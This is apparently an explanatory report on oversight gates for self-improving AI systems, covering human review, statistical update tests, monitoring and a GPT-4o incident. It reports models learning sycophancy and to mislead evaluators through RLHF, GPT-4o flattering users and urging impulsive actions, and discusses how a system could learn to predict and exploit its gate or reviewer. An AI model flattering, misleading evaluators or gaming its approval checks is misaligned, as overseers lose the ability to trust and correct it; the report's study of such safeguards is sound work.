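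The thinning extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% on those without. The share of changes without traceable AI use that had at least one human review stayed at roughly 80%, so an auditor who checked only whether a second person had signed off on them would have missed the decline in comments.

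### Learning to please the reviewer

A loop that depends on people's approval reinforces whatever wins it, and flattery often does. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a language model's answers, developers train a reward model to predict those judgments, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

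*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of how this can increase sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it conflicts with the facts. If raters favour agreement, the reward model learns that agreement is good, and training amplifies the preference. A small example, using the standard equations, illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose that raters choose an agreeable answer over an equally good critical one 55% of the time. The reward model then scores the agreeable answer higher by $\Delta r = \ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by

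$$e^{\Delta r/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise about 7.4-fold. A model that gave each answer half the time would now give the agreeable one 88% of the time, although the raters had only a slight preference for it. That raters have such a preference is well supported: *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of what people chose.

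Training might also make a model's errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models that answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and reward, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

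Later work has weakened this result considerably. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) examined the code and found that the software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received none of the passage. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and could raise its reward only by sounding more plausible. With full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

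Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the experiment measured how strongly ordinary training leads models to act on it. The flawed version is still a useful warning for anyone designing a gate, because an evaluator without the source material can judge an answer by little except how convincing it sounds.

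### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar case in a widely used product. An update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

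Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the model despite these subjective doubts because users in the test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

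The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday, April 28, they began rolling back fully to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public account, quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

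The thumbs-up signal rewarded answers that users liked in the moment, and the A/B test at the gate then checked whether users liked the model, so passing the test added little evidence that the new reward signal was sound. The testers gave the only independent warning in OpenAI's account, although it is easier to see in hindsight that they were right. Testers may often feel vaguely uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI does not say how often that happens.

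### Overriding good evidence

OpenAI's decision-makers gave too little weight to human judgement, but people also make the opposite mistake and trust their own judgement over better evidence. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was correct 75% of the time and overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%.

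They rejected 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart slightly. But correct advice was three times as common, so most of their rejections were mistakes. Their final accuracy was at most 63.9%, whereas accepting everything would have given 75%. Richer interfaces changed how often people accepted the advice but did not help them recognise when it was wrong.

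*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reluctance across ten datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong. They mostly stuck with their first judgement, which protected them from bad advice but also meant they missed much of the good advice.

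The damage such stubbornness does at a gate depends on how many of the drafts reaching the reviewer are bad. Frequent rejection does little harm when most drafts are bad, but if a good automatic test has already removed most of the bad ones, an equally suspicious reviewer will mainly reject improvements. In the bank example, a manager who has flagged certain ownership chains for years might reject the correct repair because it clears companies she is used to flagging.

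### Approval that comes too late

A reviewer can make the right decision too late. The number of extra errors caused by the delay is roughly the number of cases handled in the meantime multiplied by the difference in error rate between the old version and the new one. The ownership check that went live in Akhtyamov's simulation cut the false alarm rate by 26.3 percentage points. While such a repair waits for approval, every 1,000 alerts that should be cleared lead to about 263 avoidable investigations.

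Those investigations can lengthen the wait. Suppose the analysts who handle false alarms also review updates, and the extra work reduces their capacity from 10 reviews a day to 9. With 8 updates arriving each day, the average time in the queue doubles from half a day to a full day. Meanwhile, the evidence for each update gets older. If the rule changes again during the wait, the reviewer may approve a fix for a rule that no longer applies.

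Late approval is easy to overlook because it prolongs existing errors rather than adding new ones. Those errors come from a version that everyone had already accepted, while an organisation can trace a bad update to the person who approved it. At Argonne, for example, documentation corrections awaiting staff approval were not helping any users.

The software company in He and colleagues' study had some delay as well as thinner review. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developers in the same month. The company eventually kept up by sending many changes through automated review and approval. He and colleagues measured the delay but not any harm from it, and Akhtyamov chose the human delay in his simulation himself, so nobody has yet shown how much harm late approval does in practice.

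### When human review works

People stop errors that a system would otherwise let through. The clearest figure is the 80% resistance to wrong advice in Berger and colleagues' study, whose data included cancer diagnosis. Even in the mammography experiment, the very experienced readers gave the correct rating in 45.5% of cases with a wrong suggestion. But these are catch rates for individual cases, and a dangerous update may be harder to recognise than a wrong diagnosis.

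According to work cited in *From model failure to system harm*, oversight requires a clinician who is not only present but also has the knowledge to judge, enough attention to spare, authority over the decision and a real opportunity to intervene. Someone who approves updates similarly needs independent information, time, expertise and the authority to refuse.

Independent information means evidence that does not come from the system under review. The system's own explanations are a poor substitute. In the study of 457 clinicians, image-based explanations did not significantly protect against wrong advice. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which reports face-matching experiments, cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide before seeing the AI's answer. A reviewer of updates could likewise run a few cases of their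 own before reading the software's recommendation.

Berger and colleagues tested a stricter form of independence, in which one person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person decides if they disagree. Using judgements people had made without AI, they calculated that this method would beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The method requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

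However, the method is worse at stopping AI errors. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than people who received the AI's advice, because independent people often made the same mistake as the AI. It was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time. On these figures, the advantage disappears if accepting an AI error does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer. This may well be true for a gate on updates, since a bad update can affect thousands of cases.

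In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure left the frequency of automation bias at about 7% but made the resulting errors larger. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators had three minutes to read a passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace.

Reviewers also have to know the subject. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a research review, reports that experts and people with more confidence in their own ability were less likely to follow wrong advice. General training in AI is not enough. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training and could consult ChatGPT on fictitious cases. Those who received answers with deliberate errors scored significantly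 lower on diagnostic reasoning.

Finally, a reviewer's doubt has to be able to stop the update. OpenAI's testers reported that something felt wrong, but the company launched the April update anyway. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Under that policy, the testers' unease could have delayed the update if whoever made the decision had accepted a vague impression as a reason to wait.

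## How much protection comes from the person, and how much from the test?

In many human-gated loops, the reviewer reads only updates that have already passed a test. When such a loop does well, it is hard to tell whether the reviewer or the test prevented the failures. Akhtyamov simulated a bank's alert queue and ran the same loop on the same alerts with and without the test, which shows how much the test contributed but not how much the reviewer did.

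### The same loop with and without a test

Each run had 23,000 alerts. The rule changed after 70% of them, the loop adapted during the next 3,450, and Akhtyamov measured the result on the last 3,450. The rule changed in one of three ways: the ownership threshold rose, certain types of name match stopped counting, or the threshold came to apply to the effective stake along the whole ownership chain. Akhtyamov tested each change at three degrees of severity, with ten repetitions at each degree, for a total of 90 runs. In all of them, the old software raised too many flags after the rule changed.

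The automatic gate used the two-part rule described earlier: a draft must bring a statistically significant improvement and spoil no more than 0.5% of the correct answers. To judge the improvement from a draft meant to reduce false alarms, the gate takes the stored cases that deserve clearing. Let $n$ be their number, $b$ the number that the current version gets wrong and the draft gets right, and $c$ the number for which the reverse holds. The draft passes the first part if

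$$\hat g = \frac{b-c}{n} \quad\text{satisfies}\quad \hat g - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{b+c}{n^2}-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n^3}} > 0,$$

which means that the improvement is larger than chance would plausibly produce. The second part covers every stored case that the current version gets right, including those that deserve a flag.

The person and the test are both necessary. One draft would have stopped treating official sanctions designations as a reason to flag. It easily passed the person's review, and only the test stopped it.

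For comparison, Akhtyamov replaced this rule with a much cruder check, which passed any draft that reduced the errors visible in the latest 500 alerts. He calls this "no gate", although it is a weak automatic gate. Another version had no loop, and an engineer installed the correct repair 2,000 alerts after the rule changed.

With the full gate, the loop admitted 144 of 7,449 drafts, and none of them increased errors on a separate set of stored cases. With the crude check, it admitted 550 drafts, of which 309 were harmful. In 49 of the 90 runs with the crude check, the final software missed more than 10% of the alerts that deserved a flag, compared with about 2% for the old software.

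The table gives the average number of excess errors per run while the loop was adapting to rule changes of medium severity. Excess errors are those beyond the number the software would have made with the correct repair in place from the start.

| Arrangement | Higher threshold | Fewer match types | Effective stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, never updated | 498 | 780 | 498 |
| Loop with the crude check | 139 | 940 | 1,126 |
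| Loop with the full gate | 82 | 236 | 228 |
| Loop with the full gate, outdated labels | 498 | 780 | 498 |
| Engineer's repair after 2,000 alerts | 295 | 455 | 293 |

For two of the three rule changes, the loop with the crude check did more damage than leaving the old software unchanged. With the full gate, the same loop was the best arrangement in the table, so in this simulation the test provided nearly all the protection.

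The comparison with the engineer is less informative because it depends on the delay Akhtyamov assumed. If errors build up evenly, the engineer would have to deliver the repair within about 560 alerts for the higher threshold, 1,040 for the match types and 1,560 for the effective stake to match the gated loop. At a bank with 100 alerts a day, that is roughly 6 to 16 days, which a good team might manage.

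The simulated engineer also never makes a mistake, and no version has a person review drafts that have passed the test. Akhtyamov leaves that review to whoever deploys the system. We can therefore learn a lot from his results about the value of a test, but nothing about what a reviewer would add to it.

### Errors that stay out of sight

The crude check failed because of what the bank's analysts look at. With every flag reviewed but only 5% of the cleared alerts audited, on average

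$$\text{visible errors} = \text{false alarms} + 0.05 \times \text{missed cases}.$$

If an edit removes 40 false alarms and adds 200 missed cases, visible errors fall by about 30 while true errors rise by 160. A loop guided by visible errors will therefore tend to stop flagging. When match types had stopped counting, the loop with the crude check ended with a false alarm rate of 2.0%, the same as the correct repair, but missed 79.7% of the alerts that deserved a flag. A manager who tracked only false alarms would have concluded that the software had fully recovered.

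The crude check did little harm when the threshold rose, because the visible errors favoured raising the software's threshold, which was the right repair. A team that tested the loop only on this kind of rule change could easily have judged the check good enough.

Counting each missed case that an audit finds as 20 cases would remove the bias. But a batch of 500 alerts yields only about ten audits of cleared alerts, so the corrected figure would vary widely from batch to batch. The full gate avoids the problem by using thousands of stored cases with known answers, including the ones the software missed. A bank that had never checked most of its cleared alerts couldn't build this gate, even with good statistical methods.

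### When the test itself is wrong

The gate also failed in the opposite direction. With outdated labels, it rejected even the correct repair, leaving as many excess errors as if nobody had tried to update the software. Every draft failed both parts of the rule, so the gate's log looks like one from a loop that keeps producing bad drafts. The one clue in the log is that no draft passed in 90 runs.

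For the most severe version of the effective-stake rule, the loop found the correct repair, but the gate rejected it 24 times because of the gate's tolerance, and the software recovered in only five of ten runs. The gated loop averaged 500 excess errors on this version, compared with 408 for the engineer.

The reason is random error. The simulated agent gives the opposite of its intended answer in 2% of cases, and Akhtyamov used the same random draws for every version. Take a case that should be flagged under the old rule and cleared under the new one. If the old software slips on it, it clears the alert and is right by accident. The correct repair slips on the same case, flags it and is wrong, so the gate counts a spoiled answer. From the published rates, the severe rule change alters the answer in about 21% of cases. The expected share of spoiled answers is then about

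$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.21}{0.78} \approx 0.54\%,$$

where 0.78 is the share of cases that the old software gets right. This is just above the limit of 0.5%, which would explain why the repair passed in about half the runs. For the medium change the same calculation gives about 0.35%, comfortably below the limit, and there the repair passed in every run.

When Akhtyamov doubled the tolerance to 1%, all ten runs recovered and no harmful draft got through. He tested this only on changes to the effective stake, and no harmful drafts had got through under the stricter limit either, so the experiment doesn't show how much protection would be lost with a looser limit. He proposes scaling the tolerance to the random error expected from each draft.

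### How far the simulation carries

No admitted draft was harmful, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The gate used every other case from the stored stream and the audit used the rest, all labelled by the same rule, so a draft that passed on one half was almost certain to pass on the other. Akhtyamov acknowledges this. The gated loop's result on the final 3,450 alerts is more convincing. It missed about 1.9% of the alerts that deserved a flag, the same as the correct repair.

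All the data are synthetic, and the 5% audit rate, which causes the crude check to fail, is an assumption. A language model that writes free text, instead of choosing from a list of small edits, could also break the software in ways that no stored case covers.

Two experiments with real language models support the main finding. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), agents improved themselves on reading and programming benchmarks. When the gate accepted any update with a higher validation score, an average of 45.59% of accepted updates were inferior. Requiring stronger statistical evidence and accounting for the number of updates tested cut this to 2.78%. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a statistical gate on agents that edit a document describing their own skills. The rate of regressions fell in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark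 and stayed the same in the other. On one mathematics benchmark, it fell from 36.5% to zero.

A gate can reach zero regressions by accepting almost nothing, so these rates need to be read alongside the final scores. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* reports that its gate reached higher final scores than rival statistical gates did. The reduction in regressions probably depends a lot on how noisy the benchmarks are, but accepting any change that scores higher looks like a poor rule for language models too.

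### Gradual decline through approved updates

Akhtyamov's gate compares each draft with the version in use and allows a small loss. The gate admitted at most four drafts in any run, so the losses could not add up to much, but they could in a loop that runs for years. If each update may be 2 percentage points worse than the one before, ten updates can lose 20 points even though every one passed.

Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for a gradual decline in the standard of treatment. A trial shows that a new drug is not much worse than the current one, the new drug becomes the standard for the next trial, and the standard slowly falls as this repeats. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same process in software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The US Food and Drug Administration had already proposed letting companies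 agree on an update procedure in advance and then apply it without further review.

Repeated testing also lets bad updates through by chance. Suppose that a test wrongly passes 5% of bad updates, and a loop submits 20 of them. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

A loop can produce 20 drafts in an afternoon, whereas a drug company might take decades to run as many trials.

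Feng and colleagues simulated diagnostic software and measured its quality by sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). They considered an update acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other. They compared six policies for approving updates.

| Policy | What a new version has to pass |
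|---|---|
| Fixed | No new version is ever approved |
| Blind | Nothing |
| Reset | A test against the latest approved version |
| Baseline | A test against the original version |
| BAC (bad approval count) | Tests against every version approved so far, within a budget for mistakes |
| BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) | The same tests, but proven improvements enlarge the budget |

BAC's budget limits the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 consecutive steps to 0.2. Each test uses part of the budget until it leaves the 15-step window. Spread evenly, the budget allows each test a little over a 1% chance of wrongly passing a bad update, compared with 5% under Reset and Baseline.

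In one simulation, each new version was 2.5 points worse on one of two measures and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each version. Every two steps therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points, even though each step alone looked like a reasonable trade. Under Reset, the software accepted about nine updates, and both measures fell from about 79% to about 72%. Under BAC and BABR, it accepted about one update, and both measures stayed within about a point of their original values.

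Comparing each new version with the original prevents this decline but allows a different one. Feng and colleagues simulated versions that improved for 15 steps and then alternately worsened and improved. Baseline approved about 42 of them, because even a much worse version still beat the original. The software ended at about 75% on both measures, compared with about 80% under Reset and BAC. Testing against every approved version protects against both declines, since it preserves the original quality and any later gains.

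The stricter policies also delay good updates. When the simulated developer retrained the software on increasing amounts of data, nearly every update was good, and all the policies that allowed updates ended at about 95% specificity. But average specificity over the whole run was 92.8% under Blind and 85.8% under BAC. How strict a gate should be therefore depends on how often the loop proposes bad changes, which people can estimate only by closely examining a sample of its drafts.

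Feng and colleagues concede that their policies can't limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. An allowance of 0.2 bad approvals per 15 steps permits nearly three over 200 steps. They suggest that experts could do a thorough review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between. This is a more promising job for a person than approving each update. In the simulated decline, a single update would look like a fair trade to a reviewer, but comparing this year's version with the one from two years ago would reveal a loss of several points.

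### When the population changes

These policies assume that a version that did better last month will do better next month. In another simulation, the ranking of versions kept changing, so bad updates sometimes looked good. BAC approved fewer than one update on average, yet the software ended at 63% on both measures, compared with 77% for software that never changed. Averaged over the whole run, the gap was much smaller, about 69% against 71%.

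Never updating a model is also unsafe. In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) trained a model on early intensive-care records to predict which patients would die in hospital, then left it unchanged. Its average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions were, rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years. A model that predicted star ratings from Yelp reviews got worse faster, and its average error grew from 0.85 to 1.15 stars.

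Since the best policy depends on how the population is changing, Feng proposed a method that learns which policy to rely on. It runs several approval policies side by side, from very cautious to very permissive, and gives each a weight. If policy $j$ had loss $L_{t-1,j}$ in the last step, its new weight is

$$w_{t,j} \propto w_{t-1,j}\, e^{-\lambda L_{t-1,j}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how quickly the weights adapt. In Feng's simulations, $\lambda$ was about 1.6. At that rate, a policy whose loss is 0.1 higher than a rival's at every step has only a fifth of the rival's weight after ten steps, if they started equal.

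The software can also abstain for a fixed penalty, for instance by referring the patient to an expert. This option guarantees that the average loss won't exceed the penalty plus a chosen margin, as long as the population shifts by no more than an assumed amount from one step to the next. The margin in the simulations was 60% of the penalty, so the guarantee is rather loose.

No fixed policy did well in all four simulations, while Feng's method with 12 candidate policies matched or beat the best fixed policy in each. On the intensive-care data, blind approval did best, with an average loss of 0.075 compared with about 0.08 for Feng's method. Most of the quarterly retraining updates there were apparently good, though nobody could have relied on that in advance.

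This automatic gate relies on two people. One handles the cases on which the software abstains. The other supplies correct answers for a representative sample of current cases at every step, because the method can't learn which policy is working without those answers. Feng notes that these are hard to obtain in practice.

### What no automatic gate can guarantee

Better statistics can make an automatic gate much more reliable, but they can't get around the theorem by Moser and colleagues mentioned earlier. Let $J(p)$ be the true quality of a program $p$, and let $V(p,q)$ be the gate's decision on replacing $p$ with $q$, where 1 means accept. The theorem rules out any gate that always reaches a decision and satisfies

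$$V(p,q) = 1 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad J(q) > J(p)$$

for all programs $p$ and $q$.

The impossibility result assumes that candidates may be any programs, including ones that run without a time limit or contain a copy of the gate. It also assumes that quality depends only on what a program does, and that programs can attain at least two levels of quality. Finally, it requires the gate to accept every good update and reject every bad one. Meeting only half of that requirement is trivial, because a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad update and a gate that accepts everything never misses a good one.

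Several possible workarounds fail. A gate that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time on any pair is also impossible, because a program could work through every sequence of coin flips and turn it into a gate that never errs. Keeping the gate secret makes its weak point harder to find but doesn't remove it, and a system that observes which of its updates pass can gradually learn to predict the gate. Asking only for one improvement from a list of proposals doesn't help either.

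Guarantees are possible again if the designers set limits. Suppose each candidate must finish within $T$ steps, the loop considers at most $B$ candidates, and producing each one has a time limit. The gate can then run them all and pick one that scores higher. But this guarantee covers only the score within the time limit, so it does not rule out the sequence of updates described earlier, in which the measured score rises while the true score falls.

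A gate can also require a formal proof that each update is an improvement. If the proof system is sound, the gate never accepts a bad update, but Moser and colleagues show that it rejects infinitely many good ones.

Real loops already have time limits and finite budgets, so the impossibility theorem seldom limits them. The gap between the measured score and the real goal matters more. Moser and colleagues point out that their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program of the kind they study. Human judgement might therefore succeed, but the theorems don't show that it does. A system that could predict a reviewer's decisions well enough could exploit them as it would a program's. A reviewer is most useful when they bring evidence that the system can neither predict nor influence, such as what happened to customers after the last update.

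### What is left for people

The value of reviewing every update depends on how good the test is. In the AI advice experiment described earlier, participants rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. As a rough illustration, suppose a reviewer with the same rates reads 100 updates that have passed one of the two gates in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*.

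| Gate before the reviewer | Bad updates among 100 | Bad updates the reviewer stops | Good updates the reviewer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any higher score | 45.6 | 17.8 | 15.2 |
| Demands statistical evidence | 2.8 | 1.1 | 27.2 |

The reviewer stops slightly more bad updates than good ones behind the weak gate, but about 25 good updates for each bad one behind the strong gate. These figures are based on people judging single cases, and an expert reviewing updates might do much better. But even a reviewer who caught 80% of bad updates and wrongly rejected only 10% of good ones would stop more than four good updates for each bad one behind the strong gate. Review can still be worthwhile if a bad update does enough harm, as it might in a sanctions screen.

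A strong test does make careful review practical. In the bank simulation, the loop proposed about 83 drafts per run and the gate admitted fewer than two. Nobody would read 83 drafts attentively, but a compliance officer could spend an hour on each of two drafts.

Reviewers can also concentrate on the riskiest kind of change. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes software that can tighten its own safety rules without approval but needs a person to approve any loosening. The evidence that this works comes from Soni's tests of his own software. In the bank simulation, this approach would have blocked the worst failures, in which the loop stopped flagging. It would also have sent every correct repair to a person, since all the rule changes called for fewer flags. If nobody has time to approve loosening, the software can only become stricter, and false alarms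 will accumulate.

The test can't take over other tasks, such as choosing the objective, because it depends on them. At the bank, choosing the objective includes deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed sanctions case. The 0.5% tolerance and the 5% audit rate already reflect that choice, so Akhtyamov calls the tolerance a policy parameter. Feng and colleagues' 5-point margin is a similar choice about how much sensitivity a hospital would give up for better specificity.

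People also have to notice when the rule has changed and make sure the stored cases are relabelled. The old cases would not reveal the change, because they all agree with one another and with the old rule. Relabelling can take little work if software does it, as at the simulated bank. A colleague who works through a few dozen relabelled cases by hand could catch a badly written rule before the loop starts to use it.

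Finally, someone has to check that the test itself works. Soni pairs his safety checks with deliberately broken models that they have to catch. In one, an action could take effect without permission, and the checker found the fault and the shortest sequence of events leading to it, which was four steps long. If a change to the checker made it pass everything, the broken models would reveal the problem.

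The bank could do the same with drafts from past rule changes whose merits it already knows. A draft that stops flagging official designations should fail, though the crude check might well have passed it. The correct repair for an earlier rule change should pass when tested on cases relabelled for that change. If it failed, staff would know that the labels were out of date or the tolerance was too tight.

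The choice of test cases also matters. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) compared targeted and random tests of updates to an agent's memory. With about eight tests per update, the targeted tests detected roughly twice as many harmful updates as the random ones. Some faults appeared only on archived cases, or on decoys that resemble the situation an update is meant for but call for a different response. Someone who has handled such alerts for years is well placed to write those decoys.

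## Who notices a failure, and how soon?

Some bad updates pass every gate, and a good update can start to fail later when customers or rules change. How long the failure lasts depends on who is watching, how many cases they see and how much evidence they want before they raise an alarm, and the loop keeps updating while they gather that evidence.

### Who can see what

| Discoverer | What they have to go on | What they tend to miss |
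|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitor (software that tracks chosen figures, such as an error rate) | Every case, but only the figures someone chose to track | Failures nobody defined, and bugs in its own code |
| Reviewer | A sample of cases in full detail | Rare failures outside the sample |
| User | Their own cases, including consequences the operator never hears about | Failures that suit them or that they can't recognise |
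| Outside party | Effects on other systems, and patterns across companies | Most of what happens inside |

At the simulated bank, a customer whose payment is stuck because of a false alarm will probably complain, but one whom the software wrongly cleared has no reason to. If the bank judged its screening software by complaints, it would give a high rating to software that had stopped flagging anything.

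When a failure is obvious to anyone who sees it, people first notice it after an average of $1/(fs)$ cases, where $f$ is the share of cases in which it occurs and $s$ is the share of all cases that people examine. With one failure per 1,000 alerts and an audit of 5%, that is 20,000 alerts, or 40 updates for a loop that updates every 500 alerts. Users who can recognise the failure and report one occurrence in 20 catch it just as soon on average.

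### Adding up weak evidence

Staff often can't detect the failure from any single case, because the system has always made some errors and now makes more of them. Say the screener normally gets 2% of alerts wrong, a bad update raises this to 4%, and staff check a random 5% of all alerts, or 25 from each batch of 500. They would find two or more errors in about 9% of batches at the old error rate and about 26% at the new one. A manager who raised the alarm at two or more errors would catch the change after about four batches, but would also get a false alarm about every 11 batches.

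The cumulative-sum rule, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, combines the evidence from many batches. It keeps a running score:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right).$$

In this formula, $x_t$ is the result of the $t$-th checked case, $p_0$ is its probability at the normal error rate, and $p_1$ is its probability at the raised one. An error adds $\ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693$ to the score, and a correct answer subtracts $\ln(0.98/0.96) = 0.0206$, so it takes about 34 correct answers to cancel one error. The score keeps dropping back to zero while there is an average of one error every 50 cases. If the average rises to one every 25, the score climbs until it reaches a threshold and the alarm sounds.

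After the change, the average climb per checked case is

$$0.04 \times 0.693 - 0.96 \times 0.0206 \approx 0.0079.$$

Statisticians call this the information per case. If the bank will accept one false alarm per 10,000 checked cases, the standard approximation sets the threshold at $\ln(10{,}000) \approx 9.2$ and gives an average delay of

$$\frac{\ln(10{,}000)}{0.0079} \approx 1{,}160 \text{ checked cases}.$$

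At 5% checked, the screener has by then handled about 23,000 alerts and made some 460 extra errors, and the loop has made about 46 further updates. The delay depends heavily on the size of the change:

| Error rate rises from 2% to | Checked cases | Alerts handled | Further updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 15,600 | 311,000 | 620 |
| 3% | 4,160 | 83,000 | 166 |
| 4% | 1,160 | 23,000 | 46 |
| 10% | 110 | 2,200 | 4 |

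Tolerating more false alarms speeds up detection only slightly, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the interval between false alarms. At one false alarm per 1,000 checked cases, ten times as many as before, the delay is still about 870 cases. Checking twice as many alerts halves the delay, measured in alerts handled, so a bank that wants faster detection would do better to hire more auditors than to lower the threshold.

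The approximation is conservative. A threshold of 9.2 guarantees no more than one false alarm per 10,000 checked cases on average, and in this example it would produce far fewer. If the bank tuned the threshold to average exactly one per 10,000, a finer approximation puts the delay at roughly 400 checked cases, which is still 8,000 alerts and 16 updates.

Both figures assume that staff check a random sample and learn the right answer immediately. With the uneven review in Akhtyamov's simulation, staff would discover extra false alarms about 20 times as fast as extra missed cases. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, which adds to the delay. The figures also assume that the normal rate stays fixed at 2%. A monitor that recalculates "normal" from last month's results will adjust to a slow decline without alerting anyone.

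### What a clean trial can rule out

Companies often release an update to a few users first. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. After 500 alerts without a failure, the rate could still be 0.6%, or about 600 failures in the next 100,000 alerts. Ruling out a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases, at the same confidence, takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

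Only checked cases count as trials. If staff check 5% of the 500 alerts, $n$ is 25 and the limit is about 12%. This is a serious problem for a fast loop, because a version that is replaced after 500 alerts never gets more than those 25 checks. Results from earlier versions help to the extent that the new version behaves like them, so they are of little help in detecting a bad update, which changes that behavior.

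A short trial also misses failures that take time to develop. The simulated customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment behaved well for 60 rounds before it began to hand out refunds, so a 20-round trial would not have revealed the problem.

### A gate that passed everything

Staff who trust a gate may check what passes it less closely, and the gate can break without anyone noticing. In *MedForge-RSI*, Chen and Feng (2026) studied a loop built around a detector of faked medical scans, in which the model's weights stay fixed. In each of 20 rounds, the detector classifies 40 labelled images, reviews its errors and proposes notes for its memory or small image-analysis tools. An automatic gate runs the detector with and without each proposal, first on the same 40 images and then on 100 others. It rejects any proposal that reduces the number of correct answers at all on the first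 set or by more than one on the second.

During one batch of runs, a five-character mistake in the gate's scoring code put two arguments in the wrong order. The code then compared two missing values, treated them as equal and counted every answer as correct. The detector therefore got the same score with and without each proposal. The gate passes ties, so it accepted every proposal for a day. The main evaluation used different code and kept reporting correct scores, which didn't reveal the fault in the gate. A low score there could have meant only that a particular set-up worked badly.

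One run's decision log listed the detector without the proposal as scoring 100% overall, but with success rates of zero on both real and fake images. This contradiction pointed to a bug, which Chen and Feng confirmed by rewriting the test and comparing results.

In one set-up, the broken gate lowered accuracy by about 10 points, though this estimate depends on a single run with the bug. That run finished at 69.5%, while three runs with the working gate averaged 79.3%. Chen and Feng overstate the loss at 17.5 points because they compare the broken run only with the best working run, which reached 87.0%. When they repeated that run with fresh learning images, it reached only 76.5% and 74.5%. The detector scores 79.5% with no learning at all, so in this set-up the loop did little good even with a working gate, and it did clear harm when the gate was broken. Another version of the loop did improve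 the detector in both of its runs.

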